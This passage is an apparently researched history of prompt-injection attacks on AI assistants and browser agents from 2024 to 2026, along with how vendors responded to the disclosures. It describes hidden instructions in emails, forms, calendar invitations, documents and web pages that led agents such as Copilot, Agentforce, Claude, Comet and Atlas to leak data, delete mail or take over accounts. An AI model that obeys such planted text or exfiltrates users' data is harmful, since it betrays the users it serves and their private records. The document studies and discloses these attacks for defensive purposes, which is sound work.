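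Recall never recovered commercially. Early in 2026, Windows Central's *You won* cited unnamed sources who said Microsoft considered the current version a failure and was looking for ways to rework it. In September, the same outlet wrote that the security findings had tarnished the whole Copilot+ PC brand, in a passage quoted by Slashdot's *Is Microsoft Quietly Killing Off Its 'Copilot+ PC' Brand?* (2026). By October, Microsoft was testing Context Vault, a separate app with similar search but no automatic screenshots. Users have to install it and add material themselves, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*. The app avoids the constant recording that made Recall's database so valuable to steal, but Recall's unpopularity also gave Microsoft commercial reasons to try something else.

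### Slack AI and "intended behavior"

Slack, the workplace chat service owned by Salesforce, sells an assistant called Slack AI that answers questions by searching a company's messages. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor found that one employee could use it to steal another's private data. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attacker with an account in the same workspace who posts hidden instructions in a public channel that nobody else has joined. Slack AI can still find them, because it searches public channels even when the person asking is not a member.

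In the demonstration, the victim had saved an API key (a password that lets one program use another) in a private channel. When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, the assistant retrieved the private message and the attacker's instructions. It then displayed a false error message with a link to the attacker's server that contained the key in its address. If the victim clicked the link, the attacker received the key. The answer cited only the victim's channel as its source, so the victim would have had trouble working out what had happened.

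PromptArmor reported the flaw on August 14 and told Slack the next day that it intended to publish. Slack asked questions over the next two days. On August 19 it replied that the evidence was insufficient and that any member of a workspace could see messages in public channels, which was "intended behavior." The attacker's message was in a public channel, but the stolen key came from a private one. PromptArmor thought Slack's security team had worked quickly and in good faith, and blamed the confusion on how new prompt injection was.

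PromptArmor published its blog post on August 20, and Slack deployed a patch the same day, almost certainly because of the post. Slack (2024) began its own account with the post but did not name PromptArmor or mention the private report from six days earlier. It described the attack as possible only in "very limited and specific circumstances" and said it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data.

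Slack gave no details of the patch, so outsiders could not judge how much it covered. PromptArmor had also raised a risk it had not tested. Slack AI had started reading uploaded files on August 14, so an outsider without a Slack account might attack a company by getting an employee to upload a document with hidden instructions. SC Media asked Salesforce about this for *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, but the company did not answer. Administrators could turn off file search, but they would have learned of the risk from PromptArmor.

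### ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI had a similar disagreement with Rehberger over what counts as a security flaw. In February 2024 it began giving ChatGPT a long-term memory, which stores facts about the user and adds them to later conversations. It extended the feature to most users in early September, according to *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024), from the security news site The Hacker News.

Rehberger showed in May that an attacker could write to this memory. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes how he hid instructions in a shared document and in an image. When he asked ChatGPT to look at them, it saved false memories about him. A similar attack could delete all of a user's memories. Attacks through web pages worked less reliably, apparently because OpenAI had quietly added protection there. The main sign of an attack that a user could see was a small notice that ChatGPT had updated its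 memory.

OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue", which it did not treat as a security vulnerability. He objected that letting outsiders alter or erase a user's stored data compromises its integrity, which is a standard concern in computer security.

In June Rehberger sent a second report that showed more serious harm. OpenAI had added its check on image addresses to the web version of ChatGPT in December 2023, but its new Mac app shipped without it. Once a user asked ChatGPT to read the attacker's web page, the page planted a memory that told ChatGPT to send the attacker all later messages, both the user's and its own, through an invisible image. The leak continued even in new conversations. Rehberger called the attack "SpAIware" and demonstrated it on his own account.

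OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September, about three months later, and Rehberger presented his findings on September 20. The fix closed the image route he had used. In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, he stressed that a hostile page or document could still plant memories and that the check had gaps.

Both reports described the same memory flaw. In the second, Rehberger connected it to an ordinary software mistake, an app that lacked a check, and OpenAI fixed only the mistake. The model could still save a stranger's text to memory, which OpenAI had classed as a safety issue. This outcome gives researchers a reason to build a more harmful attack before they report, since a report that only describes the underlying weakness may get no response.

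The security firm Tenable soon examined the remaining weakness. In December 2024 it contacted OpenAI about a way to plant and steal ChatGPT memories, for example through comments on a popular website that a user might ask ChatGPT to summarize. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* records that the firm first received an automatic reply directing it to a bug bounty platform. A week later it was still explaining that its support ticket concerned a security problem. The advisory listed no fix when Tenable published it. In November 2025 The Hacker News (2025) reported that Tenable had found seven weaknesses in ChatGPT and that OpenAI had addressed some of them.

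### A warning before the first report

Anthropic acknowledged the risk of prompt injection before outsiders could report it. On October 22, 2024, it released a test version of computer use, which lets Claude operate a computer by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. In the documentation, Anthropic warned developers that in some circumstances Claude "will follow commands found in content", even when they conflict with the user's instructions. It advised developers to run the feature on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from their real one, and to keep login details and other sensitive data away from it.

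Two days later Rehberger published a demonstration, *ZombAIs*, on Embrace The Red. When Claude visited a web page he controlled, text on the page got Claude to download and run a program that gave Rehberger remote control of the machine. He used his own test machine, so nobody was harmed.

Anthropic had already conceded that this kind of attack was possible, so there was no dispute over whether the behavior was a flaw, as there had been at Slack and OpenAI. Anthropic's warning mentioned commands that Claude might follow, and Rehberger showed that one web page could be enough to take over the whole computer. Following the advice about isolation would have kept a developer's losses small, when they could otherwise have included everything on the machine.

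A vendor's warning helps careful customers protect themselves, but it also makes later reports easier to dismiss. The vendor can reply that it already disclosed the problem and that the customer accepted the risk. Researchers then have to demonstrate something worse than the documentation describes. Microsoft used similar reasoning in 2026 when it cited the documented design as grounds for closing Hagenah's report.

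Following the advice also required knowing how to set up a virtual machine. That was reasonable for a test feature aimed at developers, but much less so for the browser agents that vendors began offering the general public in 2025.

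## 2025–2026: Data theft through workplace assistants

When Anthropic released computer use, it advised developers to keep sensitive data away from the tool. Companies can't do that with a workplace assistant, because they buy it to search their mail, files and customer records. These assistants also read text from strangers, since anyone can email an employee or fill in a form on a company's website. In 2025 and 2026 researchers repeatedly used such text to get private data out of products from Microsoft, Salesforce, Google and Anthropic.

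### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's question by searching the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, then passing the most relevant results to a language model. Researchers at Aim Security spent about three months examining Copilot, and in January 2025 they found that a single email from outside the employee's company could make it leak private data. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, which got past several of Microsoft's defenses.

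The attacker's email contained instructions for Copilot but read like ordinary office correspondence, and Microsoft's filter for prompt injections missed it. The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a related subject. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote a long email that covered many common office topics. Once Copilot retrieved the email, the model followed the instructions, picked out the most sensitive information in its context and wrote it into the address of an image.

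This was the image weakness that Rehberger had reported in 2023, and Microsoft had prepared for it. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in one notation. The employee's browser would load images only from approved domains, the same kind of control that had fixed Bing Chat. However, those domains included a Teams service that would fetch content from any address. The browser requested the image through that service, which contacted the attacker's server and passed the data out of the company. Copilot also followed an instruction not to mention the email, so the employee would not have known where the answer came from.

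*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot scanning mail in the background, but in Ravia's account the employee has to ask it something first. Aim called the attack zero-click because the employee did not have to open the email or click on a link. The attacker could reach whatever was in the model's input at that moment, including the earlier conversation and any documents Copilot had retrieved. This data could be very sensitive, but it was only part of what the company stored.

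Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found further problems in May. Aim waited for the full fix before publishing. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates that fix to May, and Aim and Microsoft published on June 11. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side". He said that Microsoft had needed time to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

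Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponized a prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system. Aim's attack worked on the real product, but Microsoft said it had affected no customers, and Aim knew of none. Reddy and Gujral's paper relies on Aim's account of the attack, so it does not independently confirm the details. Microsoft provided better confirmation when it thanked Aim for the report and said it had updated its products because of it, which leaves little doubt that the report prompted the change.

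Microsoft did not fully describe its fix publicly. According to Reddy and Gujral, it began removing from incoming mail the links and images that the attack had used, and reportedly gave companies an option to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. This option offers stronger protection, but a sales department would have little use for an assistant that can't use customers' emails.

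### How serious was a 9.3?

Microsoft assigned EchoLeak the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, as INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) records. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines ratings for how hard an attack is and how much damage it can do. The US government's National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak only 7.5, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The lower score was based on the assumption that an attacker could read confidential data but not alter data or reach beyond the vulnerable component.

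STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) breaks down another 9.3 score, which Microsoft gave a similar Copilot flaw in October 2025. Microsoft assumed that the attacker could reach other components and make limited changes to data, which suggests where the extra points came from. Either reading is defensible because Copilot connects to many other services. Neither score measures how often an attack works, which matters more for a prompt injection than for an ordinary bug.

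### Two attacks on Copilot Studio

Microsoft also sells Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom agents. The security firm Zenity used it to copy a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built, and connected the copy to a test database of customer records. An outsider could make the agent reply with dozens of complete records, as many as would fit in one message, just by emailing it. Zenity called the attack AgentFlayer and presented it in August 2025. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it within two months of Zenity reporting it.

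Zenity then tested the fix. Its findings, which the Cloud Security Alliance also published, indicate that Microsoft had mainly trained or configured a filter to block Zenity's particular text. Zenity warned that more than 3,500 public-facing agents were still open to similar attacks, a figure that CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* repeats. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from large numbers, and a public-facing agent is harmless if it has no private data to give away. Still, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) admits an instinctive suspicion of security firms' reports but calls Zenity's "sobering reading."

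On November 24, 2025, another firm, Capsule Security, found a second way to steal data through a Copilot Studio agent. The attacker typed instructions into the comment field of a public form built with SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The agent that processed the form treated them as its own instructions, looked up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, and emailed them to the attacker through Outlook. Microsoft's safety system flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent still sent the data. A separate tool for preventing data loss was not triggered, because the agent had permission to send email through Outlook.

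Microsoft confirmed the flaw on December 5, 2025, and patched it on January 15, 2026, which was 52 days after Capsule found it. Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2026-21520 a week later, with a severity score of 7.5. Capsule, which called the attack ShareLeak, explained it publicly on April 15, the same day it announced $7 million in funding.

Some coverage then reported that the patch had failed, but this appears to be a misreading. Claw Times wrote that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration" and cited a VentureBeat article, which diyhaven858.wasmer.app reposted as *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026). In the article's text, "anyway" means despite the safety system flagging Capsule's request during testing. The article describes no successful attack after January 15, and neither does CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce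 fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), which was also based on Capsule's findings. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists an official fix and no known exploitation. Nobody has shown that ShareLeak still worked after the patch, though Microsoft may have left similar routes open, as it apparently did after Zenity's report.

### Salesforce changes a default

Capsule found a similar flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, and named it PipeLeak. An attacker could put instructions in the web form where a company's potential customers leave their details, then wait for an employee to ask the agent to review the entry. In Capsule's test, the agent then collected other customers' records and emailed them out. Capsule found no limit on how many records the agent would send, and the employee saw no sign of the theft.

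Salesforce had fixed a similar attack the year before. In July 2025 Noma Security reported ForcedLeak, which used the same kind of form but sent the data out through an image address. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but the registration of one of those domains had expired. Noma bought it for about $5, according to Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk*. Salesforce secured the domain and, by September 8, had stopped its agents from producing links to unapproved sites. Willison (2025) described this fix when Noma published on September 25. The fix did not cover email, which PipeLeak used instead.

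Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection in PipeLeak but called the path for sending data out "configuration-specific", because customers could require human approval before an agent sent anything. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, objected that an agent that needs approval for every operation is "not really an agent." According to Claw Times, a Salesforce spokesperson said after VentureBeat published the story that the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that its agents would now ask for human confirmation by default before email actions. Claw Times made a mistake about Microsoft's patch, so its report warrants some caution.

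If the report is accurate, Capsule's findings and the press coverage very likely prompted the announcement. Salesforce had first treated approval as the customer's decision, and it announced the new default the same day the story appeared. In 2024, its subsidiary Slack also patched Slack AI on the day PromptArmor published its findings.

The new default restricts a feature, so it protects against more attacks than a filter for one attack would. An attack with different wording or a different form would still trigger the confirmation step. The step's value depends on whether employees read what they approve, and a company can presumably turn it off if the interruptions become annoying.

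### What a CVE changed

Customers of a hosted service have nothing to update in response to a CVE. GCVE's EchoLeak record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service," and the version field in MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) contains only a dash. According to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft said it published the EchoLeak notice for transparency.

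Transparency is still useful because a company that knows when a flaw existed can search its logs for signs of theft. VentureBeat advised Copilot Studio customers to check the period from November 24 to January 15. But the flaw must have existed before Capsule found it, so a careful company would look further back. Microsoft's public description made such a search difficult because it mentioned the exposure of sensitive information but not forms or prompt injection. Customers had to wait 90 days after the patch for Capsule to explain what to look for.

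The CVEs probably did not make Microsoft act sooner. Microsoft reserved the CVE number for EchoLeak on April 9, 2025, about three months after Aim's report, and the one for the Copilot Studio flaw on December 30, more than three weeks after confirming the flaw. Salesforce changed Agentforce after PipeLeak without assigning a CVE, and it had not issued an advisory when Capsule published its findings.

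By issuing CVEs, Microsoft accepted that a prompt injection could be a vulnerability in its product and that it was responsible for fixing it. Capsule called this "highly unusual" for a platform on which customers build their own agents. OpenAI, by contrast, had closed Rehberger's first report on ChatGPT's memory as a safety issue, outside the scope of security. Microsoft's decision makes it harder for the company to dismiss later reports of such attacks as quirks of the model.

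### Files leaving through Anthropic's own interface

Anthropic had to settle the same question in October 2025. A month earlier, it had given Claude a feature that creates files by running code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. *Claude's File Feature Poses Security Risks* (Underhill, 2025) quotes Anthropic's warning that hidden instructions in files or websites could trick Claude into leaking sensitive data. By default, code in the sandbox could contact only a short list of approved domains, mostly sources of software. The list also included Anthropic's API, which programs use to communicate with Claude.

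Rehberger noticed that anyone with an Anthropic account can receive files through that interface. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes his test, in which a user asked Claude to summarize a document with hidden instructions. Claude saved the user's most recent conversation to a file and used a key for the attacker's account to upload it to Anthropic's servers, where the attacker could open it. Each upload could hold up to 30 megabytes, far more than an image address can hold. Claude refused many versions of the attack before Rehberger found one that worked reliably, which he did not publish.

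Rehberger reported the flaw on October 25. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, explaining that it was a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed, writing that "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On October 30 Anthropic confirmed that data exfiltration flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. It attributed the error to its process.

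Rehberger also suggested that the sandbox refuse to communicate with any Anthropic account except the user's own, a fix that did not depend on Claude recognizing an attack. Anthropic accepted the report but did not promptly fix the problem, and in January 2026 it released Cowork, an agent for everyday office work that used the same code environment.

Two days after the launch, on January 14, PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. A test user gave Cowork access to a folder of real estate documents and uploaded a file containing text too small and pale to see. Cowork sent a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval. This test used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In another test, PromptArmor got the more resistant Opus 4.5 to leak customer records in the same way.

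PromptArmor published without waiting for a fix. It argued that Anthropic already knew about the flaw and had made users responsible for avoiding it, so users needed to see what an attack looked like. Anthropic had advised users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection", which Willison considered unfair to non-programmers.

*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported on January 16 that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict access to files. Anthropic announced this change within two days of PromptArmor's post, although Rehberger had given the company the essential information 81 days before that post. Publicity about a new product seems the most likely reason for the faster response, although Anthropic may already have been working on the update. The announcement was less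 specific than Rehberger's proposal, which would have closed the exfiltration route regardless of what the model did.

### Calendar invitations to Gemini

Google has been more open than most vendors about the effect of outside research. In August 2025 Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair presented *Invitation Is All You Need*, a set of attacks on Google's assistant Gemini. They hid instructions in calendar invitations, which a stranger can send to anyone. When a user asked Gemini about upcoming events, it read the invitation, and the hidden instructions could make it operate the lights, shutters and boiler in a connected home. The researchers had reported the attacks to Google in February. Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, told Wired that their work had led the company to introduce defenses faster, including filters for suspicious prompts and more requests for user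 confirmation.

Wen's statement is unusually direct evidence that a demonstration affected the timing of a vendor's decision. In January 2026 the security firm Miggo showed that, despite the defenses, an invitation could get Gemini to copy details of a user's private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in some company setups. Because the data never left Google Calendar, a rule against outside links would not have stopped the attack. Google fixed this flaw as well.

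### Why new routes kept appearing

Each of these thefts needed a way to get instructions to the model and a way to get data out. Vendors can permanently close a particular route out with ordinary code, but a useful assistant has many such routes. Agentforce lost data through an image address in 2025 and through email in 2026. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, September 2026) reported a third route, SalesBleed, which used the Domain Name System. Computers use this system to look up a website's location by name, and an attacker who runs the server that answers can read data hidden in the name.

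New features create more ways for data to leak. In *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (May 2026) described an agent that Microsoft allowed to email the user's own inbox without approval. Although the email went to the person who owned the data, it could contain an external image, and opening the message could send the attacker links for downloading the user's files.

The way in is harder to close, because it relies on a model-level flaw. AgentFlayer, EchoLeak and ShareLeak all got past Microsoft's filters.

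Researchers also tend to return to products and techniques they know, so a growing number of findings does not prove that a product is getting worse. In August 2025, the security firm Varonis reported an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. A victim who clicked a link to a real Microsoft address would open Copilot with the attacker's instructions already entered. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Fixes 'Reprompt' Flaw That Enabled One-Click Data Theft From Copilot Personal*. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a June attack on the business version that combined the same entry method with two ordinary web bugs to steal emails, files and login codes. Microsoft marked that flaw critical but scored it only 6.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Varonis published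 a third Copilot attack in August 2026, which Microsoft also patched.

The team that discovered EchoLeak, now part of the security company Cato Networks, returned to Microsoft 365 Copilot as well. On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three new zero-click attacks that began with an email. They sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran in a sandbox. Microsoft had stated in its documentation that the sandbox blocked outbound traffic, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft patched the three routes on September 17, November 11 and November 15, before Cato published, and Cato knew of no real attacks.

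*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's conclusion that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But the last of the three routes stayed open until November 2026, seventeen months after Microsoft announced it had fixed EchoLeak.

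## 2025–2026: AI browsers released with a known weakness

A browser agent can read any page on the web and act in every account where its user is logged in, whereas a workplace assistant reads one company's mail and files. This access makes browser agents the hardest kind of agent to protect from prompt injection. Perplexity, Anthropic and OpenAI each released one in 2025, about three years after Willison coined the term.

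Ordinary browsers protect logged-in users with the same-origin policy, a rule from the mid-1990s that stops code on one website from reading or acting on another. This lets someone safely keep a bank account and an unfamiliar website open side by side. The rule doesn't restrain a browser agent, which moves between sites and clicks as the user would, with the user's logins. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* compares hijacking such an agent to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a hostile page made the browser send requests to another site in the user's name. By working as designed, a hijacked agent gets around the defenses engineers spent two decades building against that attack.

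Hostile text can also reach a browser agent from more places. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* lists advertisements, embedded documents and scripts as well as web pages and emails. Taking away the agent's logins would remove much of the danger, and in 2024 Anthropic advised developers to keep login details away from computer use. But an agent without logins can't answer its user's mail or order groceries, so all three vendors let their agents use logins.

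### One Reddit comment

Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, released the Comet browser in July 2025 and advertised its "enterprise-grade security", a phrase Tom's Hardware considered a red flag. The assistant in Comet's sidebar can see the current page and the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would, according to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026).

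On July 25 researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that an attacker could take over a Comet user's Perplexity account with a single Reddit comment. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes how the attack begins when the user asks Comet to summarize a Reddit page. Hidden instructions in a comment make the assistant look up the user's email address, request a one-time login code from Perplexity and read the code in the user's Gmail. The assistant then posts the address and the code as a reply to the comment, where the attacker can read both. The user does nothing after asking for the summary. Brave reported no real victims.

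Perplexity acknowledged the report and made a first fix within two days. Brave tested the fix the next day and found it incomplete. In a test on August 13 the flaw appeared to be gone, so Brave published its findings a week later. After further testing, Brave found that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack and reported the problem again. The August 13 test had shown only that the attacks Brave tried no longer worked, and an outside test can show little more than that when the weakness is in the model's behavior.

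Brave was building its own agent and had a commercial reason to criticize Comet, but it also gave competitors free advice. Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers separate the user's request from the text of the page, check each action against that request, ask the user before taking sensitive steps and keep agent browsing apart from ordinary browsing.

Perplexity rejected some reports of security flaws in Comet. In the fall, other researchers reported that a malicious link could make Comet's assistant send out the user's email and calendar data. Perplexity allegedly replied that it saw "no security impact" and marked the reports "not applicable", according to PPC Land. When the security firm SquareX said that a hidden interface in Comet could let an attacker run commands on the user's computer, Perplexity called the claim "entirely false" and said that the attack required developer mode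 and the user's consent. SquareX answered that Perplexity had silently updated Comet after seeing the demonstration, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. If so, Perplexity fixed a flaw while denying that it existed, but the only evidence for this is SquareX's statement.

### A block on local files

On October 22, 2025, Zenity sent Perplexity a more serious report, which led to a better fix. According to Zenity, a calendar invitation could make Comet open files on the user's computer and send their contents to an attacker. In one version, the agent worked in the background and the user saw no warning.

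Perplexity was slow to respond. According to a Zenity timeline that Khushal reposted in *PerplexedBrowser*, the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd raised the report to its top severity level on November 21. Perplexity contacted Zenity on December 4 and issued a fix on January 23, 2026. The company worked with Zenity on a rule in Comet's code that denies the agent any access to local files, and Zenity Labs confirmed that the rule worked on February 13, 114 days after the report.

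Zenity's report clearly led Perplexity to block Comet's agent from searching users' hard drives. Perplexity rated the report critical, worked on the solution with Zenity and closed the route Zenity had used. The block holds even when an attacker has manipulated the model, and users lost fairly little because few people need a browser agent to search their hard drive. An attacker who hijacks Comet can still try to misuse the websites where the user is logged in.

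### Anthropic's pilot

Anthropic released its browser agent, an extension called Claude for Chrome, in stages. In August 2025 it opened a pilot to 1,000 subscribers on its expensive Max plan and published the results of its own attacks on the product. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Anthropic ran them in an experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude asks for approval less often. Without the new defenses, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email made to look like it came from the user's employer asked for a mailbox cleanup, and Claude deleted the user's messages without asking the user first.

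Anthropic then added instructions on how to handle sensitive data, blocked categories of websites such as financial services, and began testing classifiers to detect suspicious content. The attack success rate fell to 11.2%. In a separate test of four attack types specific to browsers, such as form fields that people can't see, it fell from 35.7% to zero. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic wrote that it wanted the rate much closer to zero before a wider release, and advised testers to avoid financial, legal and medical sites.

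In November 2025 Anthropic opened its Chrome extension to all Max subscribers, citing a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, and better safeguards. It had also changed its test to give an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment and let it combine techniques already known to work. The attacker succeeded about 1% of the time. Anthropic wrote that this "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune. Soon afterwards, two Zenity researchers pointed out that the extension always stayed logged in to the user's accounts and had no setting to prevent this, according to Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude Chrome Extension*.

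### Atlas and an "unsolved" problem

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas on October 21, 2025, without a small pilot. Within hours, Brave published a post on attacks against AI browsers, including a new one in which Comet followed instructions hidden in a screenshot. Atlas users soon posted their own attacks. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes a web page with buttons that secretly replaced the user's clipboard contents when the agent clicked them. A user who later pasted the text could end up on a fake login page. The security firm NeuralTrust found that Atlas could mistake text pasted into its address bar for a request from the user, and TechSpot reported that an attacker could use this to make the agent delete files from Google Drive.

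The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that "prompt injection remains a frontier, unsolved security problem". He listed the company's defenses, which included special training, attack detection and two user controls. Logged-out mode keeps the agent from accessing the user's accounts, and Watch Mode pauses it on sensitive sites if the user switches to another tab. When Nolan asked OpenAI about the demonstrations, the company referred her to Stuckey's post.

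Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, approved of logged-out mode and Stuckey's candor, but thought OpenAI was leaving security decisions to users who weren't equipped to make them. When he tried Watch Mode on GitHub and a banking site, the agent kept working after he switched to another application.

OpenAI credited the December update to its own testing, in which a model tried attacks on a simulation of Atlas. The attacking model could read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see, and revise its text several times before choosing a final version. In its post about the update, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and again recommended logged-out mode. Neither this post nor Stuckey's gave an attack success rate, so customers could not compare Atlas with Claude for Chrome.

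### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offered stronger protection in February 2026, but users had to give up the agent to get it. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that uses ordinary code to limit or turn off features that could carry data out of a conversation. These include file downloads, live connections to other services, and images in answers, which Rehberger had reported as a way to leak data in 2023. ChatGPT can still browse, but it sees only saved copies of web pages, so no request reaches an attacker's server.

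Lockdown Mode also turns off Agent Mode, the feature that clicks and types for the user, so it does not make a browser agent safer to use. OpenAI first offered the setting to businesses, schools and healthcare organizations, then extended it to personal accounts in June, while maintaining that most users did not need it. OpenAI also put an "Elevated Risk" label on some features of ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding assistant Codex. Lockdown Mode covers several attack routes that outsiders had demonstrated over the years, but OpenAI named none of them, and no single demonstration stands out as the cause.

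Later that month, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the security firm LayerX had got past the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet.

### A report closed as resolved

LayerX also reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome in April 2026 and named it ClaudeBleed. The extension trusted any command that seemed to come from Anthropic's website, claude.ai, without checking what had sent it. A malicious browser extension could send its own commands and use Claude to read mail, share documents or steal code. Anthropic released a patch on May 6, nine days after the report, according to VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions*. The patch limited such commands to a fixed list of tasks.

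The security firm Manifold then found that a malicious extension could still start the tasks on the list, because Claude for Chrome did not check whether a click came from a person. The tasks included reading the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google document. The attacker needed an extension on the victim's computer that could run code on claude.ai. By default, the user also had to approve the task (The Hacker News, 2026). Users could turn that step off, and they would then not notice the theft.

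Manifold reported the Claude for Chrome flaw through Anthropic's bug bounty program on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and later closed it as resolved, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*. In July, Manifold examined version 1.0.80, the eighth release since its report, and found the relevant code unchanged. This finding comes from Manifold itself, but anyone who installs the extension can inspect its code, so a false claim would have been easy to expose.

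Manifold's attack was the first of the four July demonstrations that Constantin collected, which ranged from Claude for Chrome to an agent with a poisoned memory. Constantin argued that all four exploited the same underlying flaw. All four show how much damage an attacker can do through an agent with access to private accounts, but Manifold's attack relied on a missing check, an ordinary bug that a programmer could fix, rather than on Claude confusing data with instructions. The difficulty of preventing prompt injection therefore doesn't explain why the bug survived eight releases.

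### What Zenity did with Claude and Atlas

In August 2026 Zenity published attacks on Claude in Chrome (formerly Claude for Chrome) and Atlas, which it had reported to the vendors months earlier. To attack Claude, it only had to send the victim an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked Claude to summarize recent messages, the instructions led it to run the attacker's code in the browser. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes how Zenity copied the inbox and shared every file in the victim's Google Drive with an account it controlled. Zenity also took over Slack and X accounts by having Claude watch Gmail for login codes. Anthropic received the reports in December 2025 and January 2026 and classified them as "informative". SecurityWeek listed the findings as unpatched.

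The attack on Atlas began with a comment under a popular post on X. If a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, it could send phishing messages to all of the user's WhatsApp contacts. In a second test, Atlas filled an Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. Zenity called Atlas "the most hardened agentic browser we have tested". Most of its defenses were classifiers that judged whether something looked dangerous, and the researchers got past them. They did not bypass a limit in Atlas's code that kept the agent from pressing the final purchase button, but Amazon's shopping assistant placed the order at Atlas's request.

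OpenAI received Zenity Labs' report on January 11, 2026. On February 17 it acknowledged "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments" and said it was actively working on resistance to them. It issued no patch, and Zenity conceded that there was no single line of code to correct. OpenAI had released Lockdown Mode four days earlier, but had probably begun work on it before receiving the report.

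### Lower attack rates and a harder test

Anthropic made Claude in Chrome available to all paying customers in the same month that Zenity published. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that none of the attacks in Anthropic's original test worked on its newest models anymore, so the company had replaced that test with a harder one that used attacks from professional testers. The table shows the new results beside the earlier ones.

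| Date | Test | What Anthropic tested | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases | Pilot version, before new defenses | 23.6% |
| August 2025 | 123 cases | Pilot version, with new defenses | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards | About 1% |
| August 2026 | Professional testers' attacks | Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
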